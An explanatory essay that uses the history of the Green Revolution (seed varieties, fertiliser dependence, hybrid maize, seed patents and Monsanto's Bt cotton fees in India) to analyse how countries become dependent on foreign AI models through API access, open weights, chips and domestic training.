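# Dependence on foreign AI models and the record of the Green Revolution

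## What was the Green Revolution, and what does a country import with a foreign AI model?

The Green Revolution was a rapid rise in grain harvests in Asia and Latin America that began in Mexico in the late 1940s and reached South and Southeast Asia in the second half of the 1960s. Farmers achieved it by planting newly bred wheat and rice and using chemical fertiliser, irrigation and pesticides. Most of the countries involved imported the first seeds and a method of farming with them, and only later worked out how much of the supply they could control themselves.

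Governments now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence. Firms in the United States and China build the most capable AI models, and *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the two countries account for about ninety per cent of the computing power behind such models. Hospitals, ministries and companies elsewhere are building services on models that a foreign firm owns and a foreign government can restrict. The new seeds were also a useful technology from abroad, and there is half a century of evidence on what happened to the countries that adopted them.

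### Short plants and the input package

A high-yielding variety is a crop variety bred to give much more grain when it gets enough fertiliser and water. Herdt and Capule (1983), in *Adoption, Spread, and Production Impact of Modern Rice Varieties in Asia*, used the term "modern varieties" instead, because the new rices might not yield much without heavy inputs.

Height limited the yields of older rice varieties. Traditional tropical rice has a long, weak stem, and when fertiliser makes the head of grain heavier, the plant falls over, which agronomists call lodging. A fallen plant stops photosynthesising, and its grain rots in the water or is eaten by rats. A farmer who fertilised a tall variety could therefore harvest less than a neighbour who used no fertiliser.

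*Breeding History* (Hargrove and Coffman, 2006) describes an experiment showing that tall rice varieties yielded poorly with nitrogen fertiliser because their stems couldn't hold them up. In the early 1960s, researchers at the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines propped up tall varieties with bamboo sticks. The propped plants responded well to nitrogen and yielded about as much as varieties that resist lodging (falling over). Without the sticks, nitrogen lowered the yield.

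Breeders shortened rice and wheat plants so that they would stay upright without support. In rice, a defect in a single gene reduces the supply of a growth hormone, while in wheat, mutations in a different gene stop the stem from lengthening in response to that hormone. Shorter plants also put a larger share of their growth into grain, according to *Developmental Pathways Are Blueprints for Designing Successful Crops*.

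*The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity* (Borlaug, 1970), the Nobel Peace Prize lecture by the American scientist who bred the short Mexican wheats, reports large gains. A kilogram of nitrogen produced about ten extra kilograms of grain on the old tall wheats and twenty to twenty-five on the new ones. The best attainable yield doubled, from 4.5 to 9 tonnes per hectare. In IRRI's 1966 trials, the short rice variety IR8 averaged 9.4 tonnes per hectare, when the Philippine average was about one. These results were achieved under ideal management, and Borlaug was reporting on his own life's work. Ordinary fields yielded less. Mexico's national wheat average in 1970 was just under 3 tonnes per hectare, which was still about four times the average when the programme began.

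Fertiliser in turn created other needs. In many areas a fertilised crop needs a better water supply than an unfertilised one, and *The Green Revolution*, a chapter on the Indian case, concludes that places with erratic rain and little scope for irrigation were unsuitable for the new methods. Heavy fertiliser use also produced lush growth in which insects and disease thrived, and the fields were genetically more uniform than before, so a pest that could attack one plant could attack them all. Farmers had to pay for everything months before the harvest, so Borlaug treated credit and a fair grain price as no less important than the seed. The input package is the seed, fertiliser, water, pesticide and credit that farmers had to use together for the new varieties to be profitable.

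When Borlaug visited India in 1965, he found that scientists there had planted his Mexican wheats without the fertiliser and weed control developed alongside them, and the plots were sparse. Two scientists he had trained in Mexico had followed the full method on a few plots of their own, and those thrived, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. This is weak evidence, since there were only a few plots and the two men may also have been better growers. But IRRI's trials the next year also suggested that fertiliser mattered. IR8's yields rose as the dose increased, while those of a traditional variety fell.

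### From Mexico to Asia

In 1941 the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, sent three agriculture professors on a 5,000-mile drive around Mexico. Their report led to a formal agreement with the Mexican government in 1943. The motives were mixed. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation's Mexican Agriculture Program, 1943-1965* records that Mexico's president wanted to modernise farming, that the US government wanted a wartime ally, and that the foundation had staff to spare because the war had closed its projects in Europe and Asia.

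At that point Mexico imported more than half its wheat, but by 1956 it imported none. Better disease resistance, fertiliser and improved farming methods must have ended the imports. Stubblefield (2026), in *Borlaug Wheat and the Green Revolution*, credits the dwarf varieties, but Borlaug began crossing for short stems only in 1954, and Mexican farmers first received dwarf wheat in 1961. The programme also trained some 550 young Mexicans between 1943 and 1963, about 200 of whom earned master's degrees. A Mexican national research institute took over in 1961.

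The Rockefeller and Ford foundations then took this approach to other countries, setting up IRRI with the Philippine government in 1960. A wheat and maize centre in Mexico, now known as CIMMYT, followed in 1963. In 1962 IRRI's breeders crossed a tall Indonesian rice with a short one from Taiwan, and in November 1966 they released the resulting variety, IR8. The dwarfing genes in Borlaug's wheat came from Japan, through a geneticist in the American occupation army and a breeder in Washington State. IRRI gave free access to its germplasm, the seeds and other plant material used to breed new varieties. "Foreign technology" is a loose description of plants with such mixed ancestry, although foreign foundations paid for much of the breeding.

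Adoption in Asia was fast. India and Pakistan began testing Mexican wheat in 1963 and imported a few hundred tonnes of seed in 1965. India then bought 18,000 tonnes in 1966. By the 1969–70 season, the Mexican varieties and their descendants covered 55 per cent of Pakistan's wheat land and 35 per cent of India's. In the eleven Asian countries for which Herdt and Capule assembled figures, modern varieties covered none of the rice area in 1964–65, 10 per cent in 1969–70 and about 40 per cent in 1980–81. These figures exclude China, which had bred its own short rice by 1959. Most observers thought modern varieties covered nearly all of China's rice land by 1980.

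Adoption of modern varieties varied widely around the averages. In Bangladesh in 1979–80, they covered more than 60 per cent of the winter crop, which farmers usually irrigate with pumps, and less than 15 per cent of the crops of the other two seasons. Stubblefield attributes the country's slow start to weak domestic research. Herdt and Capule attribute it to the land, much of which lies under deep water, where a short plant has no advantage. Their explanation fits the difference between seasons better, since the same research system served all three. Weak research may still help explain why nobody had yet bred a suitable deep-water variety.

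### The parts of an AI service

In *Artificial intelligence in developing countries*, the economist Acemoglu (2020) called for "a Green Revolution for AI". He meant it as encouragement, arguing that developing countries had led the work on the new crops and could lead again with AI. He overstates the precedent. He names two Indian agronomists as the developers of IR8, but IRRI's first director credited Peter Jennings, Henry Beachell and the Taiwanese geneticist Te Tzu Chang. (S.K. De Datta, one of the two Acemoglu names, ran the trials that revealed how much IR8 could yield.) Still, the comparison is useful for a question he did not pursue, which is what a country comes to depend on when it adopts somebody else's technology.

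A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others adapt or build on for many tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of making one. Developers first collect and clean an enormous quantity of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the model, which processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever the model makes an error, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, which are numbers called weights. The learned weights make up the trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it.

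After pre-training, developers train the model further. Fine-tuning, which uses new data to adapt an existing model to a language or task, needs far less computing than pre-training. Finally, developers build an application around the model, with features such as a chat window, web search and filters. For example, GPT-5 was a model, and ChatGPT is an application that combines several models.

Building a leading AI model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and running it costs more. Every answer uses chips and electricity, and models that reason at length before answering use more of both. Many users rent computing power from cloud companies, which run the data centres. The British think tank Chatham House judges that most countries' cloud computing still depends almost entirely on American providers.

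### Four ways to use a model

API access means using a model over the internet while it runs on machines the supplier controls. This is the cheapest way to start because the user needs little more than an account and a connection. The supplier keeps the weights, decides when to change the model and can switch it off. Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models worldwide after a US government directive in June 2026.

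A supplier can also install its model in a data centre inside the customer's country, which keeps sensitive data there and under local law. But *Sovereign AI* (2025) cautions that the country still depends on any foreign cloud services and pre-trained models the system is built on. How much a government gains from local hosting depends on contractual details, such as who administers the machines, who installs the updates and whose courts can give the operator orders.

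With an open-weight model, the user downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, subject to a licence, and the developer cannot recall the weights after release. Chatham House considers reliance on foreign open models significantly better for middle powers than reliance on foreign proprietary ones, though still potentially a dependence. Running an open model is also harder than using a proprietary one. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights). At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, many times the memory of a single AI chip, so a user needs a cluster of expensive chips and people who can keep it running.

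The most ambitious course is to train a model at home, which gives a country a say over the model's data, languages and behaviour from the beginning. Woodward and Rogoyski consider keeping pace with the leaders out of reach for nearly every state, because costs at the leading edge grow by a factor of two to three and a half each year. A smaller model is more feasible, and developers can use shortcuts such as distillation, in which they train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The resulting model may be legally domestic but still get much of its ability from a foreign model.

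Countries can combine these methods. A ministry might draft letters through an API and process tax records on its own machines. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats control as a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign suppliers.

### Three kinds of dependence

It helps to ask what exactly the user would lose if the supplier walked away.

A country that depends on a foreign supplier might lose the seed or model itself. A farmer with wheat seed in the barn keeps it whatever the breeder does, and so does a ministry with a model's weights on its own disks. An API customer has no copy of the model to keep. Hybrid seed falls somewhere in between. It is a cross of two parent lines, and its offspring yield less, so the farmer owns this year's seed but buys more next season.

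A country might also keep the seed or the model but lack the inputs needed to use it. India's use of nitrogen fertiliser rose from 538,000 tonnes in 1964–65 to 1.2 million in 1969–70, when domestic factories made only about 60 per cent of that amount. For AI the inputs are chips, electricity, data centres and skilled staff. A government without chips cannot run a model, even if its licence allows every use. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal control of such infrastructure from the practical ability to operate it, and argues that weakness in a lower layer limits control of every layer above.

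Dependence on the supplier's next version takes longer to appear. *The Green Revolution* reports that Indian farmers had to replace the new seeds every four to five years or see yields decline, which made continuous research necessary. Newer varieties also brought advantages, such as IR36, which ripened in 110 days instead of IR8's 150 and so left time for a second crop in the same monsoon. A country could escape this dependence by breeding its own varieties, and by 1970 Indian breeders had produced wheats better than the Mexican imports.

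Weights do not deteriorate as seed stocks do, but a user who keeps the same model falls behind competitors, and perhaps behind attackers. How far open-weight models trail the best models depends on the measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that they are around three months behind on average. In a British and American government test published in July 2026, however, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of software break-in on none of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models, tested with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20.

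Downloading a model's weights therefore removes dependence on foreigners for that model, but not for the next version or for inputs such as chips. Training models at home reduces dependence for the next version, but a country that trains on imported chips still depends on foreign suppliers for them.

The pairs below are a hypothesis. Each rests on an assumption that evidence from farming or from AI could overturn.

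| Farming | AI | What the match assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Germplasm | Training data | Developers need it to make new versions, and access to it can be closed |
| Seed of a high-yielding variety | Downloaded weights | The holder can go on using it without the supplier |
| Hybrid seed | API access | Use ends soon after payment or permission ends |
| Fertiliser | Chips | A cut in supply quickly lowers output |
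| Irrigation | Electricity and data centres | Costly fixed works decide who can adopt |
| Public breeding stations | Domestic research and engineering teams | Local skill lets a country adapt the import and eventually replace it |

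## What did adopting countries gain, and what would waiting have cost?

Dependence on imported seed and fertiliser could still have been worthwhile if the harvests were large enough. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, estimated that the new varieties raised food-crop yields in developing countries by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010, and that income per person in 2010 would have been 17 per cent lower if the varieties had arrived ten years later. Some historians doubt that India, the best-known case, grew any more grain than it would have without the new varieties.

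### Separating the seeds from everything else

Comparing fast adopters with slow ones would not show how much countries gained from adoption itself. A government that could get seed and fertiliser to millions of farmers was probably also better at building roads and schools, and its economy might have grown faster than others even without the new wheat.

Gollin and colleagues therefore relied on the year an international research centre first released a high-yielding variety of each crop, which no adopting government controlled. Wheat came in 1965, rice and maize in 1966, cowpeas in 1974, barley in 1979, millet, sorghum and cassava between 1982 and 1984, and yams in 1990. The order largely reflected what breeders already knew, since scientists in rich countries had worked on wheat, rice and maize for decades, while cassava and millet needed far more groundwork.

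The economists then compared crops within the same country and year, so that anything affecting all crops alike, such as a general fertiliser subsidy, would not affect the comparison. They tested, for example, whether wheat yields rose relative to lentil yields after 1965, and whether lentil yields picked up after new lentil varieties were released in 1980. The sample covered 90 developing countries and 16 crops with new varieties, plus nine minor crops, such as quinoa and buckwheat, that breeders had mostly ignored. Before a release, yields of the two groups moved together. Ten years after it, the improved crop's yield was 9 per cent higher relative to the others, and after forty years it was 75 per cent higher. The gain grew slowly because farmers adopted the varieties gradually and breeders kept improving them.

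To get from crops to countries, they weighted each crop's gain by its share of the country's food production in 1961–64, before the new seeds arrived. In simplified form, the predicted ratio of yields with the new varieties to yields without them is

G = Σ sₖ × exp(aₖ × Tₖ)

where sₖ is the crop's early share of production, aₖ is the extra yearly growth in its yield and Tₖ is the number of years since its first release. Cereals gained about 1.3 per cent a year, which compounds to about 80 per cent over 45 years. A country with half its production in such cereals and half in crops that gained nothing would therefore have a predicted gain of 40 per cent. The average across the sample was 44 per cent, and countries ranged from about 14 to nearly 80.

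Finally, Gollin and colleagues tested whether countries with larger predicted yield gains also became richer, allowing for the share of the workforce in farming in 1961. In a country with half its workers in farming, a predicted yield gain of 1 per cent went with an income gain of about 1.4 per cent. They attribute the larger rise in income to workers leaving farms for more productive jobs, and to falling birth rates, which raised the share of people of working age and account for about a fifth of the effect. Countries that specialised in wheat, rice and maize had grown no faster than others before 1965, but began to pull ahead about ten years later.

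### What the ten-year delay assumes

The gains accumulate, so a late start still matters decades later. The table shows the estimated change in 2010 for the whole developing world under three scenarios from Gollin and colleagues.

| Scenario | Food-crop yields | GDP per person | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| New varieties arrive 10 years later | −15% | −17% | +4% |
| New varieties arrive 25 years later | −33% | −36% | +10% |
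| New varieties never arrive | −49% | −51% | +18% |

A ten-year delay would have lowered income per person in 2010 by an estimated $1,273, or $392 in today's least developed countries. The cumulative loss since 1965 would have been $83 trillion, about a year of world output. Income per person would have been 19 per cent lower in the third of countries most exposed to the new crops and 10 per cent lower in the least exposed third.

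The calculation supposes that the research centres had not existed and that commercial or national breeders had produced similar varieties a decade later. This delays every country, so the main limitation for a government deciding whether to adopt a foreign technology is that the calculation doesn't describe one country waiting while its neighbours went ahead. Such a country could have started with better seed, such as the quick-ripening rice IR36, and might have partly caught up. It could also have bought grain from neighbours whose harvests had grown. But it might equally have fallen behind in training its own breeders, and the study can't show which effect would have been larger.

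Gollin and colleagues say the scenario in which the varieties never arrive almost certainly overstates the return to the research. It assumes that no other source of growth would have taken their place, and the data include no such case, since the new crops had reached every country in the sample by 2010. All three scenarios leave out effects through world prices and trade, as well as environmental damage and some health benefits.

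The statistical uncertainty is also large. The standard error on the income effect is nearly a third of the estimate, so a conventional 95 per cent range for the loss from a ten-year delay would run from roughly 7 to about 26 per cent. The evidence is compatible with a loss of a few per cent but hard to reconcile with no loss at all. Gollin disclosed that he wrote early drafts while sitting on a panel that assesses the impact of the research centres.

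### Did India grow more grain?

Glenn Davis Stone, an environmental scientist, argues in The India Forum's *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint* (2023) that the Indian success story wrongly explains both the country's wheat imports in the early 1960s and its wheat boom after 1967. He attributes the imports to government policy, which put heavy industry first, used surplus American grain as cheap food for city workers, and urged farmers to grow export crops, leading them to move millions of acres from rice to jute. He credits the later boom to the higher price the government began to pay for wheat. Farmers planted more wheat and less of other crops, and total grain output went back to growing at its earlier rate.

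The evidence supports much of this. *Water and Agricultural Transformation in India* (Shah, Vijayshankar and Harris, 2021) reports that India's wheat area grew by 60 per cent between 1962–65 and 1980–83, while the area under pulses in the north-west fell from 7.1 to 4.2 million hectares. The Government of India's Economic Survey for 1998–99 puts the growth of grain output at 3.2 per cent a year in the 1950s, 1.7 in the 1960s and 2.1 in the 1970s. Growth did not exceed the 1950s rate until the 1980s, when it reached 3.5 per cent.

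Severe droughts in the mid-1960s and at the very end of the 1970s make it hard to compare growth by decade. Three-year averages reduce this problem. The yearly growth rates below are calculated from the Reserve Bank of India's *Index Numbers of Area, Production and Yield of Foodgrains*. Output per hectare is the output index divided by the land index.

| Period (three-year averages) | Grain output | Land under grain | Output per hectare |
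|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–52 to 1962–65 | 2.9% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 1962–65 to 1980–83 | 2.3% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 1980–83 to 1990–93 | 3.0% | −0.2% | 3.2% |

Stone is right about total output, and his case is stronger still for the years up to the early 1980s, when output grew more slowly than before. But about half the earlier growth had come from ploughing more land, and new land was running out. Shah and colleagues, who accept much of the revisionist history, point out that India's total sown area had almost reached 140 million hectares by the early 1970s and has barely changed since. To keep output growing at close to the old rate, farmers had to get more from each hectare. Output per hectare grew only slightly faster than before until the 1980s, when its growth rate nearly doubled and rice output rose by 4.3 per cent a year.

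So India could have grown as much grain without the new seed only if something else had raised yields. Irrigation and fertiliser on the older varieties could have provided part of the increase, and a better grain price would have encouraged farmers to use both. An Institute of Development Studies essay treats groundwater, chemicals and state purchasing as at least as important as seed. But these factors worked together with the seed. The older, tall wheat made poor use of heavy fertiliser, so a high grain price would have raised output less with the old seed.

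This also helps explain why Stone and Gollin and colleagues disagree so sharply about the same events. Stone compares India after 1967 with India's own earlier trend, and most of his evidence ends around 1980. Gollin and colleagues' 44 per cent is an average for 90 countries over 45 years, based on comparisons between crops that had new varieties and crops that did not yet have them. The average relative gain ten years after release was only 9 per cent, which would hardly have shown up in national grain statistics from the mid-1970s, especially with two bad monsoons around that time.

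Stone's point about wheat crowding out other crops could still bias the international estimate. If farmers moved fertiliser and water from lentils to wheat, lentil yields would fall, and the gap between the two crops' yields would overstate what the new wheat had added. However, Gollin and colleagues also found that yields across all food crops rose most in the countries with the largest predicted gains, which diversion alone would not produce. An Indian wheat price also doesn't explain why root crops and pulses improved in other countries after their own, later release dates. The international evidence for a real gain is stronger than the Indian evidence against one, but it can't show how much of India's growth came from the seed.

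India gained a larger grain reserve. Shah and colleagues report that imports supplied 90 per cent of the food the government distributed through its ration system between 1956 and 1960. Public grain stocks rose from 2.6 million tonnes in 1972–73 to almost 60 million in 2012–13. Stone objects that India had merely exchanged cheap imported wheat for expensive imported fertiliser.

### Regions and farmers that gained little

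Sub-Saharan Africa gained late mainly because of the crops its farmers grew. The first high-yielding varieties of cassava, sorghum and millet came almost twenty years after those of wheat, and the gains for sorghum and millet were modest. *Impact of small farmers' access to improved seeds and deforestation*, a paper on the Democratic Republic of Congo, adds that Africa's varied growing conditions lengthened the research and delayed usable varieties until the 1980s and 1990s. Gollin and colleagues collected scattered evidence suggesting that African adoption rose as much in the 2000s as in the previous four decades. Many African governments may also have managed their farm policies badly, but in the early years they had little suitable seed to distribute.

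Within India, the early gains went to Punjab, Haryana and western Uttar Pradesh, which had good irrigation and roads, according to BasisPoint Insight's *Did the Green Revolution Help Some Farmers More Than Others?*. Murgai (2001) records that Punjab's farm output grew by 6 per cent a year from 1966 to 1974, with wheat growing by more than 9 per cent and rice, which few Punjabis had grown before, by 18 per cent. National grain output grew more slowly on the Reserve Bank of India's index, even measured from the drought year of 1966–67. *Identifying technology innovations for marginalized smallholders* describes the same divide across Africa and Asia, with widespread benefits in favourable areas and few in marginal ones.

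A farmer on dry land could even end up worse off. Gollin and colleagues found signs, in a limited sample, that a crop's relative price fell after its first high-yielding variety came out. The lower price helped anyone who bought food, but a farmer who could not irrigate the crop had no extra grain to sell to make up for it.

A former research manager recalls in an Institute of Development Studies account that many sceptics in India thought the new seeds would make the rich richer and the poor poorer, with little lasting effect on output. He credits the Green Revolution and its aftermath with much of India's later fall in poverty, though undernutrition fell far less. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 189 million undernourished Indians in 2017–19, when the granaries were overflowing.

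Farm size mattered less consistently than water supply. *What Did The Green Revolution in India Do To Farm Size-Productivity Relationship?* (Batabyal, 2026) describes a U-shaped pattern in which small and very large farms produce the most and medium-sized ones the least. Small farms use a lot of family labour, while larger ones took up the new technology more readily. *Integrated strategies for enhancing agrifood productivity, lowering greenhouse gas emissions* reports a worse outcome for smallholders in Southeast Asia, who gained little because of unequal land ownership, inputs they couldn't afford and policies that worked against them.

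The economist Moscona found that the Indian districts that gained most in farming had less urban growth and less manufacturing employment. This seems to conflict with the national finding that workers left farming for better jobs, unless many of those jobs were in other districts.

### Putting a price on slow AI adoption

It is too early to measure a comparable figure for AI. ChatGPT reached the public only in November 2022, and countries suited to the new crops took about ten years to pull ahead of the others. Any estimate from 2025 or 2026 of how much a country would lose by waiting ten years is therefore a forecast, and it depends heavily on assumptions about how much AI adds to each worker's output and how quickly firms will use it.

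A fair comparison will also be harder to find for AI. Crop releases came decades apart and helped some countries much more than others because of climate and soil. A new AI model can reach most countries within days, and the places that use it most will probably be those with good internet connections, skilled workers and money, which would help them grow anyway.

A government also cannot apply the 17 per cent figure to AI. The figure comes from economies where farming employed much of the workforce and public institutions gave away seed that farmers could save and share with their neighbours. A country that pays a foreign firm each time it uses a model would keep a smaller share of any gains.

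## When did seeds make farmers dependent on their supplier?

Farmers depend on a seed supplier when they cannot sow part of last year's harvest. Growers of the Green Revolution's wheat and rice rarely depended on one, because they could replant grain they had saved. Seed saved from hybrid maize yielded much less, so most growers bought new seed every year. Later, patents stopped some farmers from replanting seed that would have grown well.

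### India's one large purchase of wheat seed

Wheat and rice plants mostly pollinate themselves. After crossing two varieties, breeders let the offspring self-pollinate for several generations, until each plant carries two matching copies of nearly every gene. Its seed then grows into a plant much like the parent. Critics have often called the Green Revolution varieties hybrids, which wrongly implies that farmers had to buy new seed every season. *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography* (Curry, 2022) cites evidence that farmers saved seed of the same variety for many seasons.

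India's 1966 order of 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed cost more than $2.5 million, or about 14 cents a kilogram. The Rockefeller Archive Center describes it as the world's largest seed purchase up to then. Pakistan and Turkey placed larger orders the next year.

India did not have to keep buying seed because farmers could replant part of each harvest. At 100 kilograms per hectare, 18,000 tonnes of imported seed would sow roughly 180,000 hectares. If each hectare yielded three tonnes, the harvest would be 540,000 tonnes, enough to sow 5.4 million hectares the next season. Farmers ate and sold much of the actual harvest, but India still had 2.9 million hectares of high-yielding wheat in 1967–68 and 4.8 million a year later, without another import on that scale.

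Stubblefield reports that Borlaug and his Indian colleagues multiplied the seed in northern India. According to ThePrint, Soviet aid supported some of the seed farms, and so helped spread wheat that an American foundation had paid to develop. By late 1969, wheats that Indian breeders had selected from the Mexican material had largely replaced the original imports. Rice started from even less seed, two kilograms of a short Taiwanese variety that an official of India's National Seeds Corporation brought home from IRRI in his suitcase in 1964.

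India still needed fertiliser and fresh varieties, but it no longer needed a foreign company or government to sell it wheat seed.

### Why farmers buy hybrid maize every year

Maize plants normally pollinate their neighbours. To make a hybrid, breeders first force maize to self-pollinate for many generations, which produces uniform but weak plants called inbred lines. They then cross two unlike lines. Each seed receives one copy of each gene from each parent, and the resulting plants are uniform and far more vigorous than either parent. Geneticists call this gain heterosis, or hybrid vigour. It occurs partly because a working gene from one parent can make up for a harmful version from the other.

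The trouble starts when a farmer sows the hybrid's own seed. Suppose the two inbred parents had different versions of a gene, A and a. Every hybrid plant is then Aa. When these plants pollinate one another, about a quarter of their offspring are AA, half are Aa and a quarter are aa, so half the plants have lost the mixed pair. The same reshuffling happens at every gene where the parents differed. The field becomes uneven, and in the simplest genetic model it loses half its hybrid vigour:

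Y₂ = Y₁ − (Y₁ − P) / 2

where Y₁ is the hybrid's yield, P is the average yield of its two inbred parents and Y₂ is the yield from saved seed. For example, if the hybrid yields 8 tonnes per hectare and the parents average 3, saved seed would yield 5.5. The yield would not keep halving its advantage in later years, because random pollination leaves the proportions of AA, Aa and aa roughly unchanged.

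This farmer is free to save seed, but doing so reduces the harvest by 2.5 tonnes of grain per hectare. Buying fresh seed is worthwhile as long as it costs less than that grain is worth, so the seller can raise the price considerably unless competitors offer similar seed.

Hybrids are profitable in only some crops. A maize plant produces many seeds and breeders can easily control its pollination, so companies could charge a premium for hybrid seed that farmers recovered from the larger harvest. Hybrid wheat is much harder to produce, and Curry reports that it covered only about 0.2 per cent of the world's wheat area in the 2010s. Chinese breeders developed commercially viable hybrid rice in the 1970s, and by about 2000 hybrids accounted for more than half of China's rice production.

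In the United States, farmers were planting hybrids on nearly all the maize land of the Corn Belt by the end of the 1930s. Howard (2015) puts the rate of seed saving in maize at as low as 5 per cent by 1960.

The sociologist Jack Kloppenburg argues that this opened plant breeding to private capital. He told GRAIN, an organisation that supports small farmers, that seed is hard to own because it reproduces itself, so companies turned it into a commodity through hybridisation and through laws that let them own it. Once farmers bought new seed every year, a company could earn a return on breeding. The large maize companies then argued that public breeders who released finished varieties were competing unfairly, and public research shifted towards work that supported private products.

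The maize blight of 1970 strengthened his case. Seed companies had bred a form of male sterility into most American hybrids because it made the seed cheaper to produce. It offered growers no other advantage, and it made the plants vulnerable to a fungus that caused losses of more than a billion dollars. Farmers who thought they were choosing among competing brands had planted much the same genetic material.

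Kloppenburg's argument fits American maize better than the Green Revolution. American farmers also gained a great deal, since maize yields per acre more than doubled by 1960 and breeding accounts for about half the increase. Governments can breed hybrids too. India tried more than 50 imported maize hybrids after the Second World War, but it had no seed industry able to keep the parent lines pure. In the 1950s the Rockefeller Foundation helped India set up four research centres, where Indian scientists developed their own hybrids. An Indian farmer who planted one would still need new seed every year, but India held the parent lines and could produce that seed.

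### How the law can stop farmers saving seed

Patents and breeders' rights can restrict farmers from saving seed even when the seed would grow well if replanted, much as a licence can restrict the use of an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. A plant breeder's right covers one variety, while a patent can cover a gene and so affect every variety that contains it.

An Indiana farmer bought soybeans from a grain elevator, planted them and saved seed from the crop. Many of the beans contained a patented gene that protects the plant from the weedkiller glyphosate. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that buying patented beans did not give him the right to grow more of them, and he had to pay Monsanto, an American seed and chemical company, $84,456. Howard judges that patents have discouraged seed saving as effectively as hybrids have.

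Most national breeders' rights follow the UPOV convention, which European countries signed in 1961. Under the 1978 version, a breeder controls the commercial production and sale of a variety's seed, which leaves farmers free to replant their own harvest. The 1991 version extends the breeder's control to all reproduction of the variety. A government may still let farmers replant their harvest on their own land, but only "within reasonable limits" and while protecting the breeder's interests.

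India did not join UPOV. Its Protection of Plant Varieties and Farmers' Rights Act of 2001 also gives breeders exclusive rights, but Section 39 entitles farmers to save, sow, exchange and share seed of a protected variety, and to sell it unbranded. Farmers can therefore supply their neighbours with seed, which the optional exception in the 1991 UPOV convention does not allow.

This right is now part of a political dispute. *Farmer groups warn MPs* (Chauhan, 2026) reports that farmers' organisations met members of parliament in August 2026 to oppose a draft seeds bill. They fear that its paperwork would burden community seed banks, and that trade talks with the European Union and the United States will push India towards UPOV's rules. The government says the new law must safeguard farmers' rights over traditional seeds (*Centre to bring law to protect farmers from fake seeds*, The Hitavada,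 2026). That does not fully answer the objection, because the 2001 Act also covers modern varieties that belong to a breeder.

Farmers who must buy seed also have fewer independent companies to buy it from. Howard describes how agrochemical companies bought hundreds of seed and biotechnology businesses and then merged until six remained. Further mergers left four: Bayer, Corteva, Syngenta and BASF. By 2022 a handful of companies made about 62 per cent of the world's sales of proprietary seed. This figure excludes seed that farmers save, so it overstates the companies' control where saving is common. Kloppenburg (2022) adds that the four largest concentrate on a narrow set of elite lines in a few profitable crops, such as maize, soybeans and cotton, while public breeding has declined.

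### Monsanto's cotton fees in India

The fight over genetically modified cotton came decades after the Green Revolution and involved a private company from the start. Monsanto launched its cotton in India in 2002. The plants contain genes from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), and produce a protein that kills bollworms, caterpillars that eat the cotton boll. By 2016, Monsanto's technology was in the seed used on more than 90 per cent of India's cotton land, according to Das's *CCI suspects Monsanto abused dominant position*.

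Indian companies did most of the remaining breeding. In *Monsanto Technology LLC versus Nuziveedu Seeds Ltd* (2019), the Supreme Court of India describes how one of them, Nuziveedu, planted Monsanto's seed beside its own cotton varieties and cross-pollinated them. It then tested the hybrids in the field, obtained official approval and sold them to farmers. Nuziveedu paid Monsanto's joint venture a per-packet fee, which Indian regulators call the trait value.

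Because the cotton was hybrid, the farmer's legal right to save seed was less useful than it would have been for wheat. Saved seed would still have carried the Bt genes, but the crop would have been uneven and probably less productive. The dispute was therefore mainly about the price of new seed.

Complainants in a competition case against Monsanto alleged that the fee was Rs 1,250 a packet in 2005, and that Bt seed cost Rs 1,700 to 1,800 when ordinary cotton seed cost Rs 300, according to Mondaq's *CCI to investigate global hybrid seeds giant Monsanto for abuse of dominance*. State governments later held prices down. According to an answer in the Parliament of India, the states refused when companies asked to raise the price of Bollgard II, a version with two Bt genes, from Rs 750 to Rs 925.

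In December 2015 the central government took control of both the seed price and the fee. The table takes the earlier state prices from Free Press Journal's *Blow for Monsanto as Centre plans to control Bt cotton seed prices* and the earlier fee from Mukherjee's *Bt cotton seed price unchanged for 2017-18* (2017). The official limits come from TaxHeal's *Govt notified maximum sale price of cotton seed for FY 2016-17* (2016), the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare and Lexplosion (2019). Amounts are in rupees per 450-gram packet of Bollgard II. The last column is the price minus the fee.

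| Period | Price to farmer | Monsanto fee | Left for seed company and dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, Maharashtra | 830 | 163 | 667 |
| 2015, Punjab and Haryana | 1,000 | 163 | 837 |
| 2016–17 and 2017–18 | 800 | 49 | 751 |
| 2018–19 | 740 | 39 | 701 |
| 2019–20 | 730 | 20 | 710 |

Monsanto lost 70 per cent of its fee in the first year and almost 90 per cent by 2019. In 2016, farmers in Punjab saved Rs 200 a packet, but those in Maharashtra saved only Rs 30. Most of the money Monsanto lost in Maharashtra went to Indian seed companies and dealers, who gained Rs 84 a packet, assuming that the earlier fee was the same in every state.

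The Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare (2026) still sets a maximum price for cotton seed. A packet cost Rs 901 in June 2026, according to *పత్తి విత్తనాలు రెడీ* (2026), a report in the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy. That is less than growers in Punjab paid in 2015, even before adjusting for inflation.

### The Nuziveedu case

Nuziveedu had signed its licence in February 2004. As governments lowered the permitted fee, Nuziveedu demanded that Monsanto accept the lower amount, and Monsanto ended the licence in November 2015. Monsanto then sued to stop Nuziveedu from selling seed with the patented genes, and Nuziveedu replied that the patent was invalid.

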